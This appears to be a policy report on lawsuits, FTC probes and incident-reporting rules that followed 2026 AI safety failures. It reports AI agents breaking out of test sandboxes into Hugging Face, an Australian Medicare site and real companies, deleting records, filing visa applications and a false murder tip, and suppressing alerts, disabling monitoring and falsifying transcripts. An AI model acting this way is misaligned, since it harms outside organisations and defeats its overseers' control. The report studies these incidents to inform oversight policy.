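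SB 53 may not have caused the vagueness. OpenAI also wrote its second framework for European rules, and the two reasons reported for Anthropic's change to its voluntary policy did not include the California law. A $1 million penalty is also a weak motive for a company that Gallagher says was worth $730 billion. If companies are writing cautiously because of the Act, they probably fear a public finding that they broke the law, or the use of that finding in other lawsuits, more than the fine.

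A stricter law might lead developers to promise less, whether it raised the penalty, banned them from weakening a framework, or made every published safety promise binding. A company that could never withdraw a pledge to pause would be reluctant to make one, and a company whose voluntary policies became enforceable could shorten them. Losing such promises would matter, since the Midas Project could bring its February complaint only because OpenAI had written down a fairly specific rule.

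Dean Ball, whom Gallagher cites as a defender of the Act's approach, goes further and argues that its lack of detailed requirements may be a strength. He thinks the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and that technical experts should lead. A legal threshold based on MASK, for instance, might soon be out of date.

But fewer promises would be a serious loss only if the existing ones affect what developers do. If a company can reinterpret a rule when it would delay a release, the rule constrains the company less than it appears to. The argument also matters less for subjects that the law requires a framework to cover. A large developer cannot respond to a higher penalty by having no framework, although it can make the framework even vaguer.

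Gallagher proposes that companies no longer write the standards themselves. She compares AI with accounting, where an expert non-profit, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the rules under the supervision of a federal regulator. Ball's objection is weaker against this arrangement, because specialists could revise a standard faster than a legislature could. But a similar board for AI would need people who understand the most advanced models, and many of them work for the companies whose rules it would write.

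A smaller amendment could leave developers free to choose their rules but require them to publish any change, exception or clarification before the release it affects. OpenAI would have had to announce how it interpreted the autonomy condition before it released GPT-5.3-Codex, and xAI would have had to announce any exemption for coding models before it tested one against the limit. Developers could still weaken their promises, but critics and officials would have time to object before the model was released.

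Federal law may override SB 53 before California can try this. According to Gallagher, the White House recommended in March 2026 that Congress override state AI laws, and it did not propose a federal requirement for safety frameworks in their place. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

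## Lawsuits and investigations over misleading safety statements

American laws against deceptive business practices are much older than SB 53 and are not limited to catastrophic risks. They cover claims about a chatbot's safeguards. In 2026 Florida, California and a group of other states used such laws to sue OpenAI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, began investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. No trial has yet tested the states' allegations.

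### What counts as deception

The FTC explained its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement, and many state laws use a similar test. A company deceives its customers if it says or omits something that is likely to mislead people behaving reasonably, and if the point is important enough to affect what they buy or do. The agency does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone, and it generally presumes that safety claims are important to customers.

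The FTC judges a claim by the overall impression it gives. A literally true sentence can still deceive, and a footnote may not be enough to correct a misleading headline. If a company aims its advertising at a particular group, such as parents, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.

A company also needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. If it advertises that tests support the claim, it must have those tests. Otherwise, the evidence required depends on the product, the harm a false claim would do, the benefit of a true one, the cost of getting evidence and what experts in the field consider enough.

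This rule makes overstated safeguards easier to challenge. An outsider may never be able to prove how often a filter fails, but an agency can ask what evidence the developer had when it published its claim. Vague praise is safer for the developer, because courts tend to treat boasts that nobody could measure as "puffery", which they expect reasonable customers to discount.

### Evolv's weapons scanners

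In November 2024, the FTC applied these rules to Evolv Technologies, which sells AI-assisted scanners that check people for weapons as they enter schools, hospitals and stadiums. Evolv had advertised that its scanner would detect weapons and ignore harmless personal items, so people could walk through without emptying their bags.

The FTC alleged that the scanner had failed in both respects. In October 2022 one of the machines at a school missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used to stab another student. Scanners also flagged ordinary school items such as laptops and water bottles. When school officials raised the sensitivity to catch knives, the false alarm rate reached 50%.

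That last detail is the most useful for judging AI safeguards, because a detection rate means little without the false alarm rate at the same setting. A scanner that raises an alarm for everybody will catch every knife. At a school with 1,000 students, a 50% false alarm rate would mean searching about 500 of them every morning. Anthropic gave no false alarm rate alongside its "over 99%" figure for Fable 5's new classifier.

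Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing. The order prohibits it from making unsupported claims about its scanners, including claims about how well they detect weapons and how often they raise false alarms. Evolv also had to let certain schools cancel multiyear contracts. It could keep selling the scanners, and its management described the case as a dispute about past marketing language.

Evolv paid no fine. The FTC usually cannot obtain civil penalties for a first deception of this kind, and in 2021 the Supreme Court ended its main way of getting refunds for customers. If Evolv breaks the order, each violation can cost it more than $50,000, but a company under no such order risks little more than legal costs, some lost contracts and some embarrassment the first time the FTC catches it. This makes *C* small in the model of incentives described earlier. The settlement also came more than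 two years after the stabbing.

### Florida and other states against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. The ten counts include violation of the state's deceptive-practices law, negligence, public nuisance and fraudulent misrepresentation, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. The state had already opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April.

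In its *Complaint* (2026), the Florida Attorney General's Office begins with material from OpenAI's page on parental controls and the reply "Not so." It goes on to quote several of OpenAI's public statements:

| Statement | Florida's answer | Can a court test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety is "core to our mission" | OpenAI allegedly gave GPT-4o, a model of 2024, one week of safety evaluation so that it could launch a day before Google's update | Hardly, because it states a priority and contains nothing to measure |
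| A LinkedIn post whose address includes the words "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" | The free version allegedly checks nobody's age, and parents receive alerts only if they have linked accounts | Yes, with test accounts |
| GPT-5 is a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" | In an international study, AI chatbots allegedly made errors in about 45% of answers about world events | Partly, though a court might call it ordinary boasting |

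The state also alleges that OpenAI's advertisements do not disclose that ChatGPT can make mistakes. It could win on its first count without proving that the slogans or omissions were deceptive, because Florida law also forbids "unfair" practices, including those that cause substantial injury to consumers.

OpenAI had made a much more specific statement about its safeguards the year before. On August 26, 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after extensive conversations with ChatGPT, sued the company. That day, OpenAI wrote in a blog post, *Helping people when they need it most*, that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". It explained that parts of the model's safety training may weaken as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly refer someone to a suicide hotline at first, but after many messages give an answer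 that its safeguards should have prevented.

An average success rate can hide this weakness. Suppose 99 in every 100 conversations about suicide are short, and the safeguards fail in 0.1% of the short ones and 5% of the long ones. The overall failure rate would be about 0.15%, so a developer could truthfully report that its safeguards work more than 99.8% of the time. But the safeguards would fail over 30 times as often in long conversations as they do on average, and people in distress may be more likely than others to talk for hours.

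The blog post could help either side. OpenAI can argue that the public knew about the weakness from August 2025, which makes it harder to allege that the company hid it. But the LinkedIn post was still online when Florida sued nine months later, and a parent who saw it had probably not read the blog. For the period before August 2025, much depends on when OpenAI learned of the problem. It wrote that it had learned this "over time", and its internal records should show how long that took.

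OpenAI says in its defence that it has built protections and keeps improving them. According to ABA Journal, it told Law360 that it was adding tools to predict users' ages and help parents monitor their children's use. In the Raine case, it has argued that ChatGPT directed the boy to seek help more than 100 times and that he bypassed its safeguards, in breach of OpenAI's terms. Florida alleges that ChatGPT never refused to discuss suicide with him. Both accounts could be accurate if the chatbot kept recommending help and kept answering, which is close to the pattern OpenAI described in its blog post.

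In mid-October, eight more state attorneys general sued OpenAI for violating consumer-protection laws, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. In November, Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that "at least eight" states were suing over ChatGPT, which would fit a total of nine if Florida filed separately. These states allege that ChatGPT harms children and deceives adults, for instance by giving dangerous medical advice and encouraging paranoia. OpenAI again pointed to its protections for children.

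A state can win a deception claim without proving that ChatGPT caused anyone's death, but it would need that proof to recover damages for a death. The amount at stake depends heavily on how a court counts violations. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), Florida wants up to $10,000 per violation, plus damages and OpenAI's profits from the conduct. The maximum penalty would be $100,000 if a court counted ten advertisements as one violation each, but $10 billion if it counted a million Florida users that way.

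### California's complaint

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over how it develops and tests models rather than over ChatGPT's conversations. The case arose from the July attack on Hugging Face.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured users and the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in sandboxes secure enough to prevent damage outside them. He also alleges that it described its experimental tests as strictly controlled and constantly overseen. He calls these assurances misleading because OpenAI allegedly broke its internal policies and kept testing when it had evidence that its safeguards were inadequate.

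The introduction to the complaint paraphrases the assurances, but the exact words will matter in court. The July attack would refute a promise like "our models cannot get out" more directly than a description of practice like "we test in isolated environments." OpenAI staff's internal beliefs about the sandbox are not deceptive statements to the public, but they can show what the company knew when it made one.

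OpenAI's technical report supports part of the state's case, since staff let a test run continue after the June 27 alert. But it conflicts with Bonta's statement that, by OpenAI's account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face informed it of the attack. According to the report, OpenAI's own security tool raised an alert on July 19, and the company contacted Hugging Face about stolen credentials the next day.

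Bonta also alleges in the complaint that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Without the number of test runs or a definition of losing control, nobody can compare the figure with another developer's.

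#### Why these two laws

California's Unfair Competition Law forbids business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, so the state need not prove intent. The state can also base an "unlawful" claim on violations of other laws, and an "unfair" claim can cover harmful conduct that no specific law forbids. This is much broader than SB 53's rule on false statements. The state alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements and that it let agents enter other organisations' systems without permission.

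The deception claim still has a weak point, because the state must explain why assurances about unreleased models mattered to people buying a chatbot subscription. Business customers who store data with OpenAI have the clearest reason to care, since agents also took administrator-level control of parts of OpenAI's own systems. The attack harmed Hugging Face regardless of whether it had believed OpenAI's assurances.

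Public nuisance law fills this gap because it does not require a false statement. It applies to conduct that interferes with the rights or safety of a considerable number of people, and it allows a court to order the source of the danger removed. California argues that unsafe testing puts any computer connected to the internet at risk and that this harm outweighs the social value of such tests.

Courts disagree about how far to extend nuisance law to modern industries. In 2017, a California appeals court upheld a nuisance judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court refused to apply nuisance law to the marketing of opioid painkillers, partly because the manufacturer no longer controlled its product after selling it. That objection would be weaker against OpenAI, which was running the agents on its own computers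 during the attack.

Other states had started with consumer-protection law alone. In August a coalition of 15 told OpenAI that it might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The coalition demanded that OpenAI preserve its records, protect employees who report harmful conduct, and stop such tests until it could show they were safe. The Pennsylvania announcement wrongly says OpenAI "released" the experimental model. The error is understandable, because consumer-protection law fits a product on sale better than an internal test. On August 24 Alabama, a member of the coalition, announced a subpoena in the Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

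#### What the state wants

California is asking the court to order changes to how OpenAI works, the return of money or property obtained through unfair competition, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per defendant per violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalties would total $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53.

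Penalties could be far higher if a court counted misleading statements instead of incidents. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for deceptively marketing pelvic implants, an amount based largely on the number of misleading communications the company had distributed. OpenAI's assurances about testing may have reached a very large audience, but the state would have to prove the content of those assurances and how many people received them.

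The orders could matter more than the money. A judge could, for example, require stronger isolation or outside checks before OpenAI resumes a certain kind of test. No other authority in the American cases covered so far has given itself a say over a developer's internal testing. But the judge would have to depend on experts to decide which precautions are adequate.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to OpenAI's detailed reports, stronger safeguards and cooperation with Bonta's office. *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) reports that Bonta had said in September he was also examining Anthropic. Other companies' difficulties might help OpenAI argue that its testing met the industry's standard, but they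 are no defence to a claim that it misled people about that testing. No court had ruled on either claim when IBTimes UK reported on the filing.

### The FTC's demands

In mid-October the FTC sent civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, to OpenAI and Anthropic. The agency confirmed the demands to CBS News, which reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that it was looking for possible violations of consumer-protection law. A source told Axios that the FTC had requested documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. According to Engadget, it also requested marketing materials.

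The FTC can use the marketing and incident records to compare a company's claims with the evidence it held when it made them, as the agency did with Evolv. For Anthropic, it could look for internal estimates of narrow jailbreaks from before June 9, when the company called Fable 5 "safe for general use". The agency has not said that either company broke the law, and a demand for documents is not an accusation.

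The FTC also reportedly plans to question top executives and send demands to third parties. CBS News calls these third parties organisations, Engadget calls them AI companies, and neither names METR. METR would still be an obvious source of evidence, because its staff investigated the July attack from inside OpenAI's offices. If the FTC obtained METR's records, it would have an account of the attack that OpenAI had not written. Other developers might then hesitate to open their files to outside investigators.

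### Documents that arrive late

A court can force a company to produce documents that no journalist or researcher could get. Florida's complaint, for example, uses evidence from a different case, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its non-profit structure. In May 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had to read entries from his private diary to the jury. Within a month, Florida quoted some of his writing from 2017, which had become public only through the trial, as evidence that OpenAI put profit ahead of its mission.

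Most of Florida's allegations about rushed safety testing, by contrast, are based on press interviews and former employees' public statements. If the case survives OpenAI's early objections, the state can demand test results, internal messages and launch schedules, and take sworn testimony from the people who wrote them.

Authorities have weaker tools for obtaining evidence before they sue. California served its subpoena at the end of September. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes the allegation as "stonewalling". OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. A judge can settle such disputes, but each one takes time.

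California filed its suit four months after the attack on Hugging Face. The state's motor-vehicle department had suspended Cruise's permits 22 days after the crash in San Francisco. The suspension took Cruise's driverless cars off the road at once, while a complaint only starts a lawsuit. California could ask for a preliminary injunction, which would take effect before a trial, but it would have to persuade a judge that it was likely to win.

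Lawsuits sometimes change a company's behaviour long before a judgment. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raine family sued. It may have been planning them already, so the timing suggests but doesn't prove that the lawsuit prompted them. A developer that expects to be sued may also fix its safeguards in advance, without anyone outside the company noticing.

### When candour becomes evidence

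Both states use OpenAI's more honest publications against it. Florida quotes the company's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, in which it warned that the model might give advice on committing crimes, to show that OpenAI knew of the danger. It also quotes a 2025 post in which OpenAI admitted that an update had made GPT-4o "overly supportive but disingenuous". According to the Associated Press, Bonta cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, as well as a later research report that more capable models are harder to supervise.

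The 80 incidents show the problem most clearly. OpenAI could report them only because it had looked for them and counted them, while a developer that never looked would have had nothing to admit.

Whether candour helps or hurts a developer in court depends on the type of claim. In a deception case, a prominent and timely warning usually helps, because it narrows the gap between what customers believe and what the developer knows. Anthropic wrote at the launch of Fable 5 that it was probably impossible to prevent all universal jailbreaks, so it would be hard to accuse the company of promising otherwise. In a negligence or nuisance case, the same warning can hurt, because it proves that the developer knew about a danger and went ahead. California's suit includes both deception and nuisance claims, so OpenAI could cite one of its reports to defend against the first, and the state could use the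 same report as evidence for the second.

Developers can have a strong financial incentive to hide failures. Suppose a failure will cost a developer $100 million in liability if it becomes public, and there is a 30% chance that it will become public even if the developer hides it. If the developer publishes, it pays $100 million. If it hides the failure, it pays on average 30% of the sum of $100 million and any extra penalty for concealment. That penalty would have to exceed about $233 million for publishing to be cheaper. If courts halved the liability of developers that disclosed promptly, the penalty would only have to exceed about $67 million.

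These numbers are invented, and they leave out the trust a developer may gain by being open. OpenAI published its August report on the Hugging Face attack after 15 states had threatened it with legal action, or at about the same time, and it kept disclosing incidents in September and October, so the prospect of lawsuits evidently didn't silence it. But Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack in July, so OpenAI could not have kept it secret. Failures that only the developer can see are a harder test of its candour, and the chance of discovering them may be far below 30%.

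American courts generally do not let plaintiffs use a repair made after an accident to prove that the defendant was negligent, because otherwise companies might be afraid to make repairs. This rule often does not cover the company's analysis of what went wrong. A developer therefore takes less legal risk by retraining a filter than by explaining in writing why the old one failed, although other developers would learn more from the explanation. Some reporting laws go further and protect those who report a failure early.

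Banning the use of candid reports in court would let a developer admit a failure in an obscure technical paper, keep advertising its product as safe, and then object when a state quoted the paper. Judges could instead reduce penalties for a company that disclosed a failure promptly and corrected its advertising at the same time. A company that disclosed the failure but didn't correct its advertising would get no reduction, because its customers would still be relying on the old claim.

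## Incident-reporting rules and the incidents reported late

A lawsuit over a failed safeguard can begin only after people outside the company learn of the failure. Incident-reporting rules are meant to make that happen sooner by giving developers a deadline for telling an authority. California and the European Union both had such rules in the summer of 2026. Yet *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief from the research institute GovAI, reports that the public learned of recent incidents only through independent research and voluntary disclosures. These disclosures came from the developers, the companies that the developers' AI agents had broken into, and government testers.

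### When developers found out, and when they told anyone

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found it | When it told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent in an Australian Medicare website | June 19 | By August 12 | September 10 |
| Three break-ins during Anthropic's tests with the contractor Irregular | From April | July 24 | July 27, for the two organisations it could reach |
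| A fourth break-in during such a test | January | August | After the discovery in August |
| Visa applications by Anthropic's test models | May and August | Late September | October 8 |
| False murder tip from an Anthropic model | July 18 | September 28 | October 7 |

#### Medicare

In June 2026 OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased model without the usual safeguards of its public products, and had asked an agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of Australian government emails and text messages to reconstruct what happened next. Early on June 19, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then turned to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and found a way to run commands on its server without an account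 or password. It read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, while reviewing old runs after the attack on Hugging Face. On September 10, it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff found the email about 36 hours after it arrived, confirmed the flaw on September 15 and took the website offline that evening. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on September 19, 92 days after it happened. OpenAI did not know about the breach for up to 54 of those days, then knew for at least 29 before telling the agency. The news took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

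The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), he also wanted investigators to find out why the government's own systems had missed the breach. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing on October 6. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. He said the company had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information", and agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

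Australian officials rated the impact as low, and the deputy prime minister called it "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But OpenAI did not run the server, so in August it could not easily judge how serious the flaw was. While OpenAI gathered facts, anyone else who found the flaw could have exploited it.

#### Irregular

Irregular is an Israeli security company that builds and runs hacking tests for AI developers. In its prompts for these tests, Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic believed this, but the test machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the companies, so Anthropic had unknowingly overstated a safeguard. Anthropic conceded in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that checking the connections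 carefully beforehand might have prevented the break-ins.

Anthropic began looking for such incidents on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. It searched 141,006 test runs and had identified three incidents by the next day. In the most serious, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after identifying the target as real. The two organisations Anthropic could initially reach had not noticed anything.

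The search was quick, but the AI agents Anthropic relied on to do it missed a set of transcripts. While assembling records for METR in August, Anthropic found the January incident in that set. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as severe.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude seemed to believe that its targets were simulated. In its later assessment, Anthropic wrote that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards that belief, and that Anthropic should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said about itself. It also disclosed that Opus 4.7 had deleted records at the company the model attacked, which Anthropic had not mentioned in July. A developer that reports quickly will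 get some things wrong, so a short deadline needs to come with a duty to correct the first report.

Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure, and said the company fixed the fault the same day. According to Bloomberg, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google have all disclosed hacking incidents in tests that Irregular oversaw. Nolan (2026) reported in August that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model had breached another company's systems after a third party's misconfiguration. Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies in May, according to the Ukrainian site Bzh.life.

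Anthropic did not discover the January break-in until it searched its records. If it had noticed the break-in at the time and told the others, they could have checked their own tests months earlier. It could have warned them under an agreement, described by the Future of Life Institute (2025), that lets these four developers and others share vulnerabilities and threats, although the institute found the details of the agreement's use unclear.

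#### Visa applications and a murder tip

On October 8, Anthropic told the State Department that its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. The applications were incomplete, the department processed none of them, and nobody had hacked its systems. The Polish report *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, from RMF24, says Anthropic detected the incidents in late September.

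Accounts conflict on when the visa applications were submitted. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates 19 of them to August 2025 and one to May 2026, which would mean that most went unnoticed for over a year. MeriTalk, citing the New York Times, dates all 20 to between May and August 2026, as does HuffPost's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ*. In that case, the models submitted most of them after Anthropic had announced tighter controls on July 30.

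In a separate test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. It submitted an invented tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*). The website's filter marked the tip as spam, and detectives never saw it. Anthropic told the police 81 days later. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*).

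Anthropic took 72 of those 81 days to find the tip and nine to report it. The Irregular incidents also went undiscovered for months, and notice came three days after discovery. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery would have made little difference in either case, though it could have shortened OpenAI's delay over Medicare by at least two weeks.

### The rules

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Publicity | Penalty |
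|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Governor's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | Reports are confidential; anonymised yearly summaries start in 2027 | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
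| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Much the same as in California | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Yearly reports by the office | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | "Without undue delay" | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No duty to publish | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
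| EU code of practice, for companies that sign it | The same events, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | Two days for infrastructure, five for cybersecurity, ten for a death, 15 for the rest | AI Office | No duty to publish | None of its own |
| White House Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | Any incident | Immediately | The government and those affected | Its head demanded openness towards the public from Anthropic | None stated |

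President Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force on October 4 under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. On October 9, after Anthropic's disclosures, the group declared that notifying those affected and repairing the harm was "not optional". UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that the reported demand came with no way of checking compliance and no sanctions. According to MeriTalk, Clayton said on October 17 that the group was considering mandatory reporting. It has until about February 1, 2027, to send its recommendations to the president. Until Congress or an agency turns the demand into a rule, a company that ignores it faces no known penalty but risks the government's displeasure, which can do serious harm, as Anthropic found in June.

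A month earlier, the administration's unpublished framework for advanced models included no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents that models cause before release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The companies consulted on the framework were working largely from memory.

The Force's demand is the only one of these rules that requires a developer to inform the victim. If OpenAI had reported the Medicare breach to California and Brussels on the day it found it, Australia would still not have known. Ordinary data-breach laws usually require the organisation that lost the data to inform people, which works poorly when that organisation, like Services Australia, has not noticed the intruder. Australia is considering its own reporting requirement for AI-related cybersecurity incidents, which OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome.

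### How the incidents fit the definitions

| | SB 53, and RAISE if in force | EU AI Act | EU code of practice | The Force's demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | No, according to California officials, though one clause is arguable | Doubtful | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach | Yes |
| Medicare | No | Doubtful | Arguable, because officials rated the impact as low | Yes, if it covers victims abroad |
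| Visa applications | No | No | No | Yes |

At a California State Assembly hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53. Most of the law's definition of an incident supports him. Nobody died or suffered bodily injury, and the damage was far below $1 billion. Late in the bill's passage, legislators had narrowed some categories of incident to cover only events that caused harm.

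KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives a second reason, that the Act expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion applies only to the Act's clause on deception, and only to evaluations designed to bring out that deception. ExploitGym, the hacking test OpenAI's agents were taking, was not designed to test whether they would deceive OpenAI.

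The clause might still cover the agents that falsified transcripts, if they did so to subvert OpenAI's monitoring and if the state accepts that the behaviour showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Snow spoke 16 days before METR and OpenAI published their reports. In September, a spokesperson for his office told Mission Local only that SB 53 does not aim to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

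GovAI writes that OpenAI notified the EU authorities of the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) describes a report to the European Commission about a different incident, in which OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring. OpenAI may have filed two reports, or one account may be mistaken. The Commission confirmed the report Hennis describes, but not when it arrived or which article it was filed under.

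In either case, OpenAI had more reason to report to the EU than to California. It signed the code of practice in 2025, and the code covers serious cybersecurity breaches even if nobody is hurt. The code also says a report is "not an admission of wrongdoing", so a company can file one in a doubtful case without conceding that it broke the law. Wrongly deciding not to report could also bring a larger fine in the EU. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, a 3% fine would be $600 million, or 600 times SB 53's maximum for one violation. OpenAI's decision to notify the EU therefore doesn't show that EU law required it, and Hennis doubts that the wiki incident met the Act's definition.

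### OpenAI's amendments to SB 53

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. The company had opposed SB 1047, a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, believes it would have covered the Hugging Face attack.

Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes OpenAI's proposal, which would require developers to monitor models "under training or evaluation" for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wants stronger protection against models that get around a developer's internal security.

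The Hugging Face attack fits this description. The Medicare breach fits if internal file names and unpublished statistics count as confidential information. The visa applications and the murder tip don't fit, because the models used public forms and didn't bypass any security.

The passage Engadget quotes requires monitoring but does not mention reports. Monitoring alone would still help, because it could shorten the months before discovery, which made up most of the delay in nearly every case. But unless California also changed its definition of a critical safety incident, a developer could detect another attack like the one on Hugging Face within an hour and still not have to report it to the state.

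### Near misses and the number of reports

GovAI makes seven recommendations. It recommends that reporting rules include near misses and cover training, evaluation and internal use. It also calls for independent investigations of serious cases, more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer, and rules on which data developers must preserve. Finally, it recommends testing legal protection for early reporters, and checking that developers fix what failed and that the rest of the industry learns from it.

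*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines a near miss as an event that could have caused real-world harm but did not. Hennis points out that the EU code already calls for companies to consider near misses when they reassess their safety frameworks, but does not require them to report near misses to the AI Office.

OpenAI's decision to let a test run continue after the June 27 alert shows what such a duty could achieve. A report on this near miss would have been due on June 30 under RAISE's 72-hour deadline, or on July 12 under a 15-day deadline, a day after the attack on Hugging Face began. An early report would have helped only if the recipient had understood it and been able to intervene, and SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to stop a test. But somebody at OpenAI would have had to write down why the run could safely continue,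 and might have changed their mind while doing so.

One objection to requiring reports of near misses is that the authority would receive more than it could handle. The first scan in Anthropic's large search flagged 9.2 million of 481 million transcripts, or about 1.9%, and the review of those confirmed four incidents of the severity Anthropic was looking for. If every flagged transcript counted as a near miss, the authority would receive about 2.3 million reports for each serious incident. Developers might even welcome this, because the authority could easily overlook a damaging report among millions of trivial ones.

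A narrower trigger would avoid most of the problem. The rule could require a prompt report whenever an agent enters a system its developer does not control, or gets past a barrier meant to contain it, even if no harm follows. Developers could summarise all other events every few months, grouped by cause. OpenAI says it has informed more than 100 organisations of incidents involving misaligned agents, and a small office could read that many reports.

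Under this trigger, the visa applications would appear only in a summary. That seems right for 20 incomplete forms, but not if a model were submitting thousands, so the rule would also need a threshold for repetition.

### Records, and tracing an agent to its developer

All the late discoveries depended on old records. If Anthropic had deleted its test transcripts after 90 days, its August search could not have found the January break-in, and its July search would have covered only the period since late April. GovAI therefore wants the law to specify which data developers must preserve.

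Keeping the records and searching them both cost money. OpenAI said in the autumn that it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data with some 7,000 specialised processors. The review goes back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). At that rate, a month's search costs at least $15 million. A smaller developer couldn't afford this, though it would also have fewer runs to search.

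How long to keep customers' conversations is a harder question, because people confide in chatbots. Anthropic stores traffic from Fable 5 for 30 days. If it took as long to notice an incident as OpenAI did with Medicare, the conversation behind it could already have been deleted. Tests contain far less private information, so a law could require developers to keep test records much longer than customers' conversations. It should also require copies that agents cannot alter.

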